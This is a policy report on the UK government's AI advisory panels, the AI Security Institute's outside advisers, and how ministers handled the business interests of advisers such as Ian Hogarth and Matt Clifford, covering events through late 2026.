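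On 28 January 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced a government unit to study how AI affects jobs and advise on when new policies are needed. An expert panel would support the unit, according to Markson's *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (2026).

Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and Future of Work panel* lists five members: the economists Daniel Susskind and Diane Coyle, Abby Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), Naomi Weir of the business group CBI, and Mike Clancy, leader of the trade union Prospect. The government invited Gilbert to join, according to IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026).

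This panel mixes individual experts with representatives of organisations, two roles that the copyright group and the AI Council kept largely separate. Bectu described the members as representatives of industry, academia, civil society and trade unions. Clancy and Weir can reasonably argue for workers and employers, but nobody would expect an economist to speak for academia in the same way. Readers of the panel's advice would need to know whether each member was giving a personal judgement or an organisation's position.

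The unit soon became part of a new, larger institute, which also took over its work programme, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*. The panel may have moved with the unit. There is no clear evidence yet that the panel's advice has changed a policy.

### The panel on responsible AI in government

Ministers recruited more openly for the Responsible AI Advisory Panel of the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and runs digital services for the state. They invited applications in July 2025 through the Central Digital and Data Office's *DSIT seeks AI experts for new Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025), and the panel first met on 2 March 2026.

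The panel's chair is Jeni Tennison, executive director of Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data. The UK government's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* page lists Lawrence, formerly of the AI Council, and Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, among the members. Under the government's terms of reference, the panel advises officials and ministers on the responsible use of AI across government. It can challenge the government's approach and reports directly to a minister, but has no executive powers.

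The panel's terms call it an "informal stakeholder group", but the UK government's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary minutes* (2026) call its members "independent experts". The difference affects whether members should have to declare their interests. Calling the panel informal may also make it easier for officials to treat the code for scientific committees as optional.

At the first meeting, members discussed how to work together and what to achieve in the first year. They wanted to give practical advice that could influence real projects. The second meeting took place in June, as Tennison wrote in the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026). The panel had met only twice by then, so it had had little time to change anything.

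### How the panels compare with the code for scientific committees

The UK's code for scientific advisory committees sets standards for recruiting members openly and publishing their interests. These standards are useful for judging any group whose advice the government presents as expert, including panels of stakeholders, which the code is not aimed at.

The GDS panel came closest to open recruitment because it advertised. The AI Council relied on invitations, as did the panel on work for at least some of its members. An invitation can bring in someone who would never apply, but it also lets ministers choose people whose opinions they already know.

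Most of these bodies were more open about their work. The AI Council published summaries of its meetings, and its terms required departments to respond to any recommendation at the next meeting. This rule was valuable because it made it harder for ministers to ignore advice without explanation. The summary of the GDS panel's first meeting came out two months after the meeting. For the copyright group, the government published attendance lists, which show who had access to officials but not what each organisation asked for.

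Disclosure of members' interests is the weakest area. The council's page linked to its terms, reports and minutes but not to a register of interests. The GDS panel's page has short biographies that list members' jobs and some of their other roles, which are helpful but cannot replace full declarations like those of the EU's scientific panel.

### UK panels on AI in late 2026

The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 left several panels without their original sponsor. The UK Government's fact sheet on the changes assigns policy areas and some public bodies to new departments but does not mention the advisory panels. The table lists the panels with a public role or membership and what is known about their position.

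| Panel | Who takes part | How they joined | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel | Experts from universities, companies, charities and the public sector | Open call | GDS moved to the culture department |
| College of Experts | 71 specialists in science and technology | Competitive applications | New sponsor not named in the fact sheet |
| AI and future of work panel | Economists, business, unions and a research institute | Invitation, in at least one case | Its unit joined the AI Economics Institute |
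| AI Energy Council | 15 organisations | Not stated | The energy department, its other sponsor, remains |
| Home Office working group on AI | Led by a chair whom the department's ethics committee agrees by majority | Not stated for ordinary members | Home Office not affected by the changes |

The table may include panels that no longer meet. Members of the GDS panel may have to persuade two departments instead of one, because GDS now belongs to the culture department while the Cabinet Office leads on the use of AI in public services.

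The UK government's *AI Energy Council* (2025) lists network operators, power companies and large technology firms, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Under the council's terms, they advise on AI's demand for electricity and low-carbon ways to meet it. The list includes no consumer organisation, although households may care how the cost of new power and grid connections is shared.

The Home Office group has more formal checks on its output. Under the UK government's *Artificial intelligence and emerging technologies working group terms of reference*, its parent committee must approve any report before it goes to the minister or the public. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy Expert Group* (2025) describes another panel, which was to advise DSIT on developing a single strategy and so would have no obvious role once the strategy was finished.

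The College of Experts most closely resembles the wider group of advisers that ministers promised when they closed the AI Council. It covers science and technology generally, and members volunteer for up to five days a year, compared with about eight for the AI Council. They may have a short conversation with officials, join a workshop or review a document. The University of Liverpool (2026), which has two members in the college, reported that nearly 1,200 people applied, so about 6% were successful. DSIT launched the college on 18 June 2026, less than five weeks before the government announced that the department would close.

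Of the bodies in the table, only the college and the GDS panel are known to have invited applications openly. Both have chosen their members, so anyone hoping to join in late 2026 would need to wait for a vacancy or a new round.

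## Outside advisers to the UK AI Security Institute

The government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023, the month the AI Council last met. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The taskforce relied on outsiders because the government had almost no specialists in the most advanced ("frontier") models. When Hogarth arrived, DSIT employed one, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join and later became a vice-chair of the EU code. By mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It now needs part-time advisers less for technical knowledge and more for a second opinion.

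### The external advisory board

The taskforce named seven initial members of an expert advisory board on 7 September 2023.

| Member | Main post at the time |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder, Alignment Research Centre (ARC); formerly at OpenAI |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Chair, Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
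| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, an intelligence agency |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor; chair, Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |

Three of the seven board members were serving security officials, so only four were outside advisers in the usual sense. The taskforce wanted the board to connect AI researchers with the security services because some risks from advanced models, such as cyberattacks, concern both. Stokes-Lampard's role was to speak about the use of AI in front-line services. None of the seven worked for a leading AI developer or came from a consumer or civil liberties group.

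The taskforce did not describe an open call, and it gave no term of office, schedule of meetings or rate of pay. It said all its appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the business appointment rules, which restrict the jobs people can take after leaving government.

The taskforce did not explain how that policy would work for board members. In the same report, it announced a partnership with ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests advanced models and shares its initials with Christiano's research centre. The taskforce did not say how the two were related or whether Christiano would stand aside from decisions about the partnership.

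The board was active in its first year. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, written in 2024, Hogarth thanked the members for their support, naming Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins among them, but did not describe any advice they had given.

It is unclear whether the board still exists. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's website still mentioned an advisory board of "national security and machine learning leaders such as Yoshua Bengio". But the website is slow to reflect changes. At the end of November, it still listed the institute as part of DSIT, four months after the government had moved it to the Cabinet Office. The board probably lasted into 2026, but Bengio is the only member the institute has named recently.

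### How DSIT handled Ian Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had invested in several companies whose technology the taskforce would study. He and DSIT's permanent secretary, its top civil servant, agreed on how to handle these interests. The table summarises the arrangements in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a public register last updated in February 2025.

| Interest | Within the institute's scope? | What happened |
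|---|---|---|
| Shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera | Yes | Hogarth sold them |
| Shares in Stability AI | Yes | Hogarth arranged to receive no personal gain from them |
| Investment in Faculty | No | Hogarth sold it anyway |
| Partnership in the investment firm Plural | Some of its investments | Hogarth stayed but left certain decisions to others |
| Other companies, not named | No | No restrictions |
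| Spouse's investments, not named | No | No restrictions listed |

Under an unusual condition of the sales, Hogarth received the shares' price as of June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of what they were worth when he sold them. For example, if a stake was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £400,000 when he sold it, he would have received £100,000. He therefore could not profit if the institute's work or the AI boom made a company more valuable before he sold.

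DSIT did not publish the size of the holdings, the dates of sale or the names of the buyers. The buyers' identities matter because anyone who paid the June 2023 price for shares that had since risen paid less than they were worth.

Hogarth also had to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and could not pass non-public information to his outside businesses. He remained a general partner at Plural and chair of the company Phasecraft, and held several other directorships. At Plural, he agreed to take no part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to give up any direct economic interest in such companies, unless he was only a passive minority investor in a collective fund.

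The promise of confidentiality is the hardest part to enforce, because an investor who learns how quickly models are improving cannot forget it when deciding whether to back a company that uses them. Recusal dealt with this for companies directly within the institute's scope, but Hogarth could still make decisions about the many other businesses that gain or lose from progress in AI.

Much therefore depended on how officials defined the institute's scope. The register does not name the interests they placed outside it, so nobody else can check whether those decisions were sensible. Hogarth's decision to sell the Faculty investment suggests that he, at least, thought some holdings outside the scope could still look bad.

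Even so, DSIT required and disclosed more than the European Commission did with its industrial AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. DSIT removed Hogarth's most direct financial interests and publicly named the companies involved.

DSIT listed Hogarth's first term as 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024 and his second as ending on 9 December 2025. The first term lasted exactly 18 months, the usual limit for a direct ministerial appointment, but DSIT did not say in the register that this was one. It also did not list his hours or pay.

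When DSIT last updated the register, the end date for Hogarth's term was only planned. The institute's website still named him as chair in June 2026, so either ministers had extended his term or the page was out of date.

### Who leads the institute now

A full-time director leads the institute day to day. The founding director was Oliver Ilott, who came from the prime minister's office. After DSIT promoted Ilott in 2025, Adam Beaumont from GCHQ became interim director, as reported in Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

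Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer in August 2026, while Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had long advised the government on AI and had helped set up the institute.

Jade Leung moved from full-time official to part-time adviser in September. She had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and stepped back for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs for the prime minister and which is separate from the 2023 taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

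The Cabinet Office said only that Leung would give strategic advice on AI safety and security. It did not mention hours, pay, an end date or a declaration of interests, and did not name the institute's chair. If these are direct ministerial appointments, government guidance calls for a fuller announcement.

Leung helped to build the institute's research programme, so she can probably give useful advice from the first day, but she is less suited to telling ministers whether the programme is any good. An outside board, if it still meets, would be better placed to do that.

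### The Alignment Project's advisers

The institute has a second, more specialised group of advisers for the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems act as people intend. It launched the fund in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and later raised the total to £27 million.

The AI Security Institute lists seven expert advisers, who are to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project:

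- Yoshua Bengio
- Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley
- Zico Kolter, head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University
- Sydney Levine, a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, whose place the list marks as still to be confirmed
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
- Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the non-profit Redwood Research

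All seven advisers work outside the UK or for a foreign-owned company. The institute has not said how it chose them, how much time they give or whether it pays them. *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), an announcement by Lincoln's university, Boston University, describes the project but not her duties.

The advisers have no stated role in choosing which projects to fund. The institute described the procedure in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Applicants first submitted a short outline, which the institute's "research sponsors" judged on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on a full proposal.

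After that, the sponsors had to step aside and a separate panel assessed the full proposals, so that nobody who had helped write one could argue for it. A selection board made the final decisions. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the sponsors' first review onwards.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, to develop an AI system designed to be safe and to reason in ways that people can inspect.

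Bengio was therefore an adviser to the fund and the founder of an organisation that received money from it. If the advisers had no part in individual decisions, Bengio did not need to recuse himself from this one. But advisers who guided the fund's research focus could help or harm a proposal without voting on it, because relevance to that focus was among the criteria. When it announced the grant, the institute could have settled the matter by saying what Bengio had and had not taken part in.

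The funders raise a similar problem. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so AI developers had a say in which safety research went ahead, under a programme led by the institute that tests their models. But the fund would have been much smaller without their money, and the institute's panel assessed every full proposal regardless of the funders' views.

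The advisers may now have little to do. When the institute announced the grants, it expected to open another round in summer 2026. It has since closed applications and says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

### Reviewers and visiting researchers

Outside experts have also worked for the institute on particular tasks, such as assessing the full proposals to the Alignment Project. The institute did not mention a fee for these reviewers in its guidance to applicants.

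In 2023, the taskforce also brought in academics who kept their university jobs. Yarin Gal became its research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped to plan the research programme before the AI Safety Summit that November. The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project lent its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to the taskforce on secondment. They helped to design tests of how advanced models affect society.

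These people did the work as well as advising on it. Gal, for example, held a management post, so the taskforce could use an academic's knowledge every week, not just at board meetings. But a researcher on loan may later seek grants from the institute or publish on the same subjects, so they need to declare their interests as much as a board member does.

### The International AI Safety Report

Outside experts have had their most visible role in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Countries at the 2023 summit agreed to such a review, and the UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government says an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The latest edition is from February 2026.

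The chair leads the work. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and Bengio and the other experts had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments can comment through an expert advisory panel but cannot order changes.

Each member of the panel needs a nomination from a participating country, the United Nations, the EU or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl count 29 nominating countries, while the government's notices give 30. Some countries chose officials and others chose academics. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and Brazil nominated a professor at the University of São Paulo, according to the list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Members advise the chair and promote the report's findings at home.

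The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) states on its contributors' page that the panel gave only technical feedback and does not endorse any particular policy. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation, such as the US and China, to take part in the same scientific exercise. It also means that a minister gets an account of the evidence from the report but has to look elsewhere for policy advice.

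The arrangement gives the writers more independence than the chairs of the EU's code had. Joining the writers is difficult for an outsider because the nomination procedure applies only to the panel.

Bengio has held three of the roles around the institute, as a board member, an Alignment Project adviser and chair of the international report. He has also held several posts with the EU and the UN. Few people have the same standing with both researchers and governments. But when one expert advises so many bodies, agreement among those bodies is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate advisers.

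### What is known of the advisers' influence

There is clear evidence that the institute itself influences the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November 2026, he quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee, including its view that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The letter also warned of significant limitations in current safety techniques. Burnham then set out principles for an agreement on AI among the G20 countries, whose summit the UK will host in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

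The advice in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) came from staff. According to the letter's heading, De Zoete and Burnikell sent it as the institute's directors. Outside advisers may have helped to form its judgements, but the institute has not said so.

De Zoete also represented the institute at the UK Parliament's October hearing on AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, gave evidence for his new employer, Resolution. Parliament's published witness list did not include Leung or any of the 2023 board members.

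The institute has published no minutes or advice from its external board. The public therefore cannot tell whether the board's members changed the institute's priorities or only approved what the staff had already decided.

Some secrecy is reasonable for a board that includes the head of an intelligence agency. Notes on a model's ability to help with a cyberattack could be useful to attackers. But the government could publish the members' names, their declarations of interests and the number of meetings without revealing such details, much as the Commission does for the EU's scientific panel.

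An independent board could be especially useful in the institute's relations with AI companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still judge the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Staff who need a company's permission for their next test have a reason to avoid offending it. An adviser with another job and no stake in the company has less to lose by telling ministers that a test was too narrow or that a developer had held something back.

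## Matt Clifford as AI adviser to UK prime ministers

Matt Clifford, the first vice-chair of the institute's advisory board, also worked for two prime ministers from rival parties. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, made him his representative for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Keir Starmer's Labour government had him write its AI Opportunities Action Plan and then help carry it out. Clifford kept other jobs throughout. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money.

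### Three posts in two years

The dates below come from DSIT's public register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. The information on his working time comes from a list of direct ministerial appointments that the UK Government gave Parliament in December 2025.

| Post | Dates | Appointed under | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister's Representative to the AI Safety Summit | 1 August to 2 November 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Not listed | Not listed |
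| Lead reviewer, AI Opportunities Action Plan | 22 July to 3 September 2024 | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | 4 to 8 days a month | Not listed |
| Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | From 13 January 2025, with a planned end of 12 January 2026 | Keir Starmer and Peter Kyle | 1 day a week | Unpaid |

The MP who requested the list had asked for each appointee's pay, but the minister gave no figures. Direct appointments are unpaid by default, so the reviewer's post may have been unpaid.

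Clifford's term as reviewer lasted six weeks at four to eight days a month, or about 6 to 12 days for a plan covering the whole of AI policy. Under the terms of reference in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), DSIT officials supported him, and he was to draw on research and on interviews with people in industry, universities, government and civil society. He reported to Kyle, and the government committed to publishing the result.

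As adviser, Clifford reported to both Starmer and Kyle. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), he was to advise on carrying out the plan, attracting talent and strengthening the UK's own AI capability, and to act as an ambassador to leading AI companies. One day a week is a lot for a post of this kind. According to the same December list, Yoshua Bengio works 26 days a year on the international safety report and Ian Hogarth works 10 as chair of the institute.

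Clifford announced in June 2025 that he would step down for personal reasons (Nugent, 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*). Six months later, the government's list of appointments still showed his as "live" and misdated the start of his term by a year.

### How much of the action plan the government accepted

The government published Clifford's 50 recommendations and its response on the same day, 13 January 2025. It said it would take all 50 forward, but law firms disagree slightly about how many it accepted in full. Burges Salmon's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and Government Response published* counts 48, with partial agreement to the other two. Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published* counts 47 and describes the other three as partly agreed or already under consultation. One of the doubtful cases was recommendation 13, a copyright-cleared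 collection of British media for training AI. Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) noted the government's slight reservations about it.

The AI Council's 2021 roadmap had been much less successful. Ministers took up most of the council's subjects but avoided its most expensive requests. The government accepted a costly target from Clifford's plan, agreeing in its response, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, to expand the computing capacity under UK control at least twentyfold by 2030.

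The acceptance rate overstates Clifford's personal influence. More than four months passed between the end of his term as reviewer and publication, which gave ministers time to settle their answers. The officials who helped Clifford also worked for the minister who would respond, so they could warn him about ideas that had no chance of being accepted. Some recommendations may also have come from these officials.

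### What the government had delivered

In its one-year report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the UK government said on 29 January that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. It had opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, designated five AI growth zones for data centres, and set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. One-third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service now involved AI.

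The government assessed its own progress, and it could count a commitment as met while much of the work remained. For instance, it credited the growth zones with £28.2 billion of investment but listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" as a task for the coming year. It had delivered one million AI courses towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. The closest match to recommendation 13 was the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for licensing digitised cultural material, which was in a pilot phase with 12 institutions.

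Outside reviewers mostly accepted the count but questioned the progress behind it. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation and was still working with regulators on sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under supervision. techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) strongly welcomed the update but called for a focus on delivery. City AM's *Ambition and delivery are not aligned* (2026) said that the money had arrived but questioned whether the infrastructure was keeping up. Feng Li, a business professor, was less patient, criticising "a predictable flurry of reassurance" in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* (2026).

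Progress since January is harder to measure. The government has published plans by its "AI champions" for getting particular industries to use more AI, but its *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* describes them as independent and not formally part of its strategy. DSIT, which had tracked progress, closed in July, and no single department is now accountable for all 50 actions.

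### What DSIT disclosed about Clifford's interests

Under the terms of reference for the action plan, officials would work with Clifford to "identify and address" any conflicts of interest. While he was writing the plan, the public could not check how they had done so. DSIT first published his interests on 10 October 2024, five weeks after his term as reviewer ended, in response to a freedom of information request.

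The request concerned Faculty, an AI company in which Clifford held shares. In its *Response* (2024), DSIT said it had no count of the conflicts of interest it had identified, but that its top official had agreed "comprehensive and robust mitigations" with Clifford. It released his letter of appointment but withheld the value of his shareholdings as personal data.

The register lists about 40 companies in which Clifford held shares directly, including the defence company Helsing. He also had money in several private funds. The register does not list what Entrepreneur First owned, although Clifford co-owned the firm and was, according to the register, its chief executive.

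In January 2025, a week after the action plan came out, the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale reported that Clifford had also not declared his role on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invests in AI. He had joined the board in June 2024, the month before he began the review. Varun Chandra, Starmer's business adviser, had created the fund. According to *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, DSIT said the role was omitted because Clifford had left, but Hakluyt Capital said he had stepped down only that week, after the newsletter began asking questions.

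The headline was harsher on Clifford than the evidence justified, because the failure to publish the role was mainly DSIT's. The newsletter's own understanding was that he had told DSIT about it and that officials had left it out of the register. ARIA (2024) included the role in its own register of 10 October 2024, the same day DSIT published a register without it. Anyone who knew to look at ARIA's website could have found it.

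Clifford replied that the Hakluyt role was unpaid and that he had attended no board meetings and given no advice on any AI company. He agreed that it was crucial to manage any actual or perceived conflict, and believed DSIT's arrangements did so. DSIT said he had declared all relevant interests in full, but didn't explain why it had published only some of them. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called this a "failure of government".

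Two months later, the newsletter obtained the missing list through another freedom of information request. Entrepreneur First held stakes in 449 technology companies, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. DSIT had reportedly considered the list commercially sensitive, but the department could probably have released it at the start, since it did so later. The number of stakes is a poor guide to how much Clifford stood to gain, because a stake in a new company may be tiny or worthless. The stake in Accurx clearly had value. Accurx had earned at least £27 million in four years from selling software to the health service, and Entrepreneur First held about 12% of the company for Clifford and other investors. Clifford said he had never worked on any health policy related to Accurx.

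Critics also connected Clifford's business interests to his position on copyright. According to Kobie's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, he had argued that AI companies should be allowed to train their systems on copyrighted work. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group with an Entrepreneur First executive on its board, campaigned for the same change. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, objected that ministers who listen only to those who would benefit from a policy will always hear that it is a good one. None of this shows that Clifford shaped his advice to suit his investments. An investor in start-ups may sincerely believe that what helps start-ups helps the country, which is a reason for ministers to consult other people too.

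### The conditions on the adviser post

DSIT was more open about the adviser post. It updated the register after the appointment and included 15 conditions, which Clark (2025), in *Matt Clifford*, a written answer of 21 January, told Parliament were on the government's website. The main ones applied to any company with a significant business in AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure:

- Clifford could make no new investments in such companies and could not change the size of his holdings without permission.
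- He had to stay out of all public procurement decisions.
- He had to leave any discussion of a matter in which he had a financial interest.
- He could take no part in Entrepreneur First's investment decisions, or advise its companies in these fields, until 10 weeks after his term ended.
- He had to try to sell his Faculty shares for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement.

Clifford had sold his Faculty shares by 24 February 2025, according to the update history in DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). He was allowed to keep his other holdings, although DSIT had been stricter with Hogarth's AI holdings.

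Freezing a portfolio stops an adviser from trading on what he learns in government, but he can still gain if his advice makes the companies he has already invested in more valuable. The rule on leaving discussions was meant to deal with this, but Clifford, like the EU's industrial AI envoy, advised on too much of the industry for anyone to apply it literally. Officials presumably applied it only to decisions about particular companies.

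### Clifford's move to Anthropic

The argument resumed in September 2026, more than a year after Clifford said he was leaving Downing Street. On 2 September, Anthropic announced that he would run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which uses Anthropic's models under a commercial licence.

Officials had known since 31 July, according to a letter from the science minister to Parliament (McDonald, 2026). They decided that recusal and confidentiality rules would be enough, and agreed the rules in August. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, disagreed. In the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would ever be too large for recusal.

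Clifford resigned two days later, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The government asked him to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor. For that period, McDonald barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* points out that nobody has alleged Clifford did anything improper. Both ARIA and Anthropic said he had been kept away from their commercial dealings.

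The dispute exposed a gap in the conditions on Clifford's earlier post as adviser, which restricted his investments for 10 weeks after he left but did not ban him from working for an AI company. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to be cautious. Clifford had also been vice-chair of the advisory board of the institute, which tests Anthropic's models. Neither Onwurah's letter nor McDonald's reply mentions that board, and it is unclear whether he had left it.

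### Speed and access against openness

Appointing Clifford directly gave ministers the speed they wanted. He began the review within weeks of Labour taking office and finished his term before the autumn, whereas the European Commission took almost a year to recruit its scientific panel by open call. Clifford could also speak directly to the prime minister, which no panel member in the EU or the UK could expect to do every week.

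The drawback was that nobody else could compete for the work, and outsiders learned about his interests late and in pieces. Clifford might still have won an open competition, since he had run the summit and knew both the industry and Whitehall. But ministers would have had to say what they were looking for and consider someone with fewer investments. An industry source quoted by Democracy for Sale accepted that governments should involve entrepreneurs, but objected to giving "one man" the job of writing the policy.

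Publishing Clifford's declarations of interests would have been much easier for the government than running a competition. DSIT already held the declarations when he started the review and could have put them online that week. By waiting, it made ordinary business interests look like something it wanted to hide.

### Who has done the job since

Starmer's next AI adviser was Jade Leung, who kept her post at the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. Her appointment avoided the problem of an adviser with a venture capital portfolio, but it meant that the prime minister's adviser also worked in the government's own AI programme.

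When Leung stepped back in September 2026, the Cabinet Office said a new adviser would follow "in due course". Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer, was still looking for one on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that the adviser would work in the Downing Street policy unit on jobs, frontier AI and public services. That sounds more like a staff job than a one-day-a-week role for an investor.

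Others now have the access that Clifford had. One is Lord Vallance, who was science minister before he joined the AI Taskforce. Kanishka Narayan is the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unlike an adviser, he has to answer questions in Parliament.

James Wise of the investment firm Balderton Capital is the closest parallel to Clifford on conflicts of interest. The government made Wise Sovereign AI Champion for 10 days a year from November 2025 and chose him to chair the Sovereign AI Unit. Clifford advised on policy for the whole industry, whereas Wise's unit invests public money in individual companies. Recusal should therefore be easier to apply in Wise's case, but it also matters more. His listed term as champion ended on 21 November 2026.

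The rules have changed since Clifford's appointments, though perhaps less than the dispute justified. In October 2025, public guidance replaced the UK government's *Updated Desk Note on Direct Ministerial Appointments*. Under the current guidance, the announcement of Clifford's adviser post should have included his hours and end date, but it did not. Departments still decide whether to publish a direct appointee's declaration. McDonald has ordered a review of how the business department manages conflicts, and Burnham's next AI adviser will work in Downing Street.
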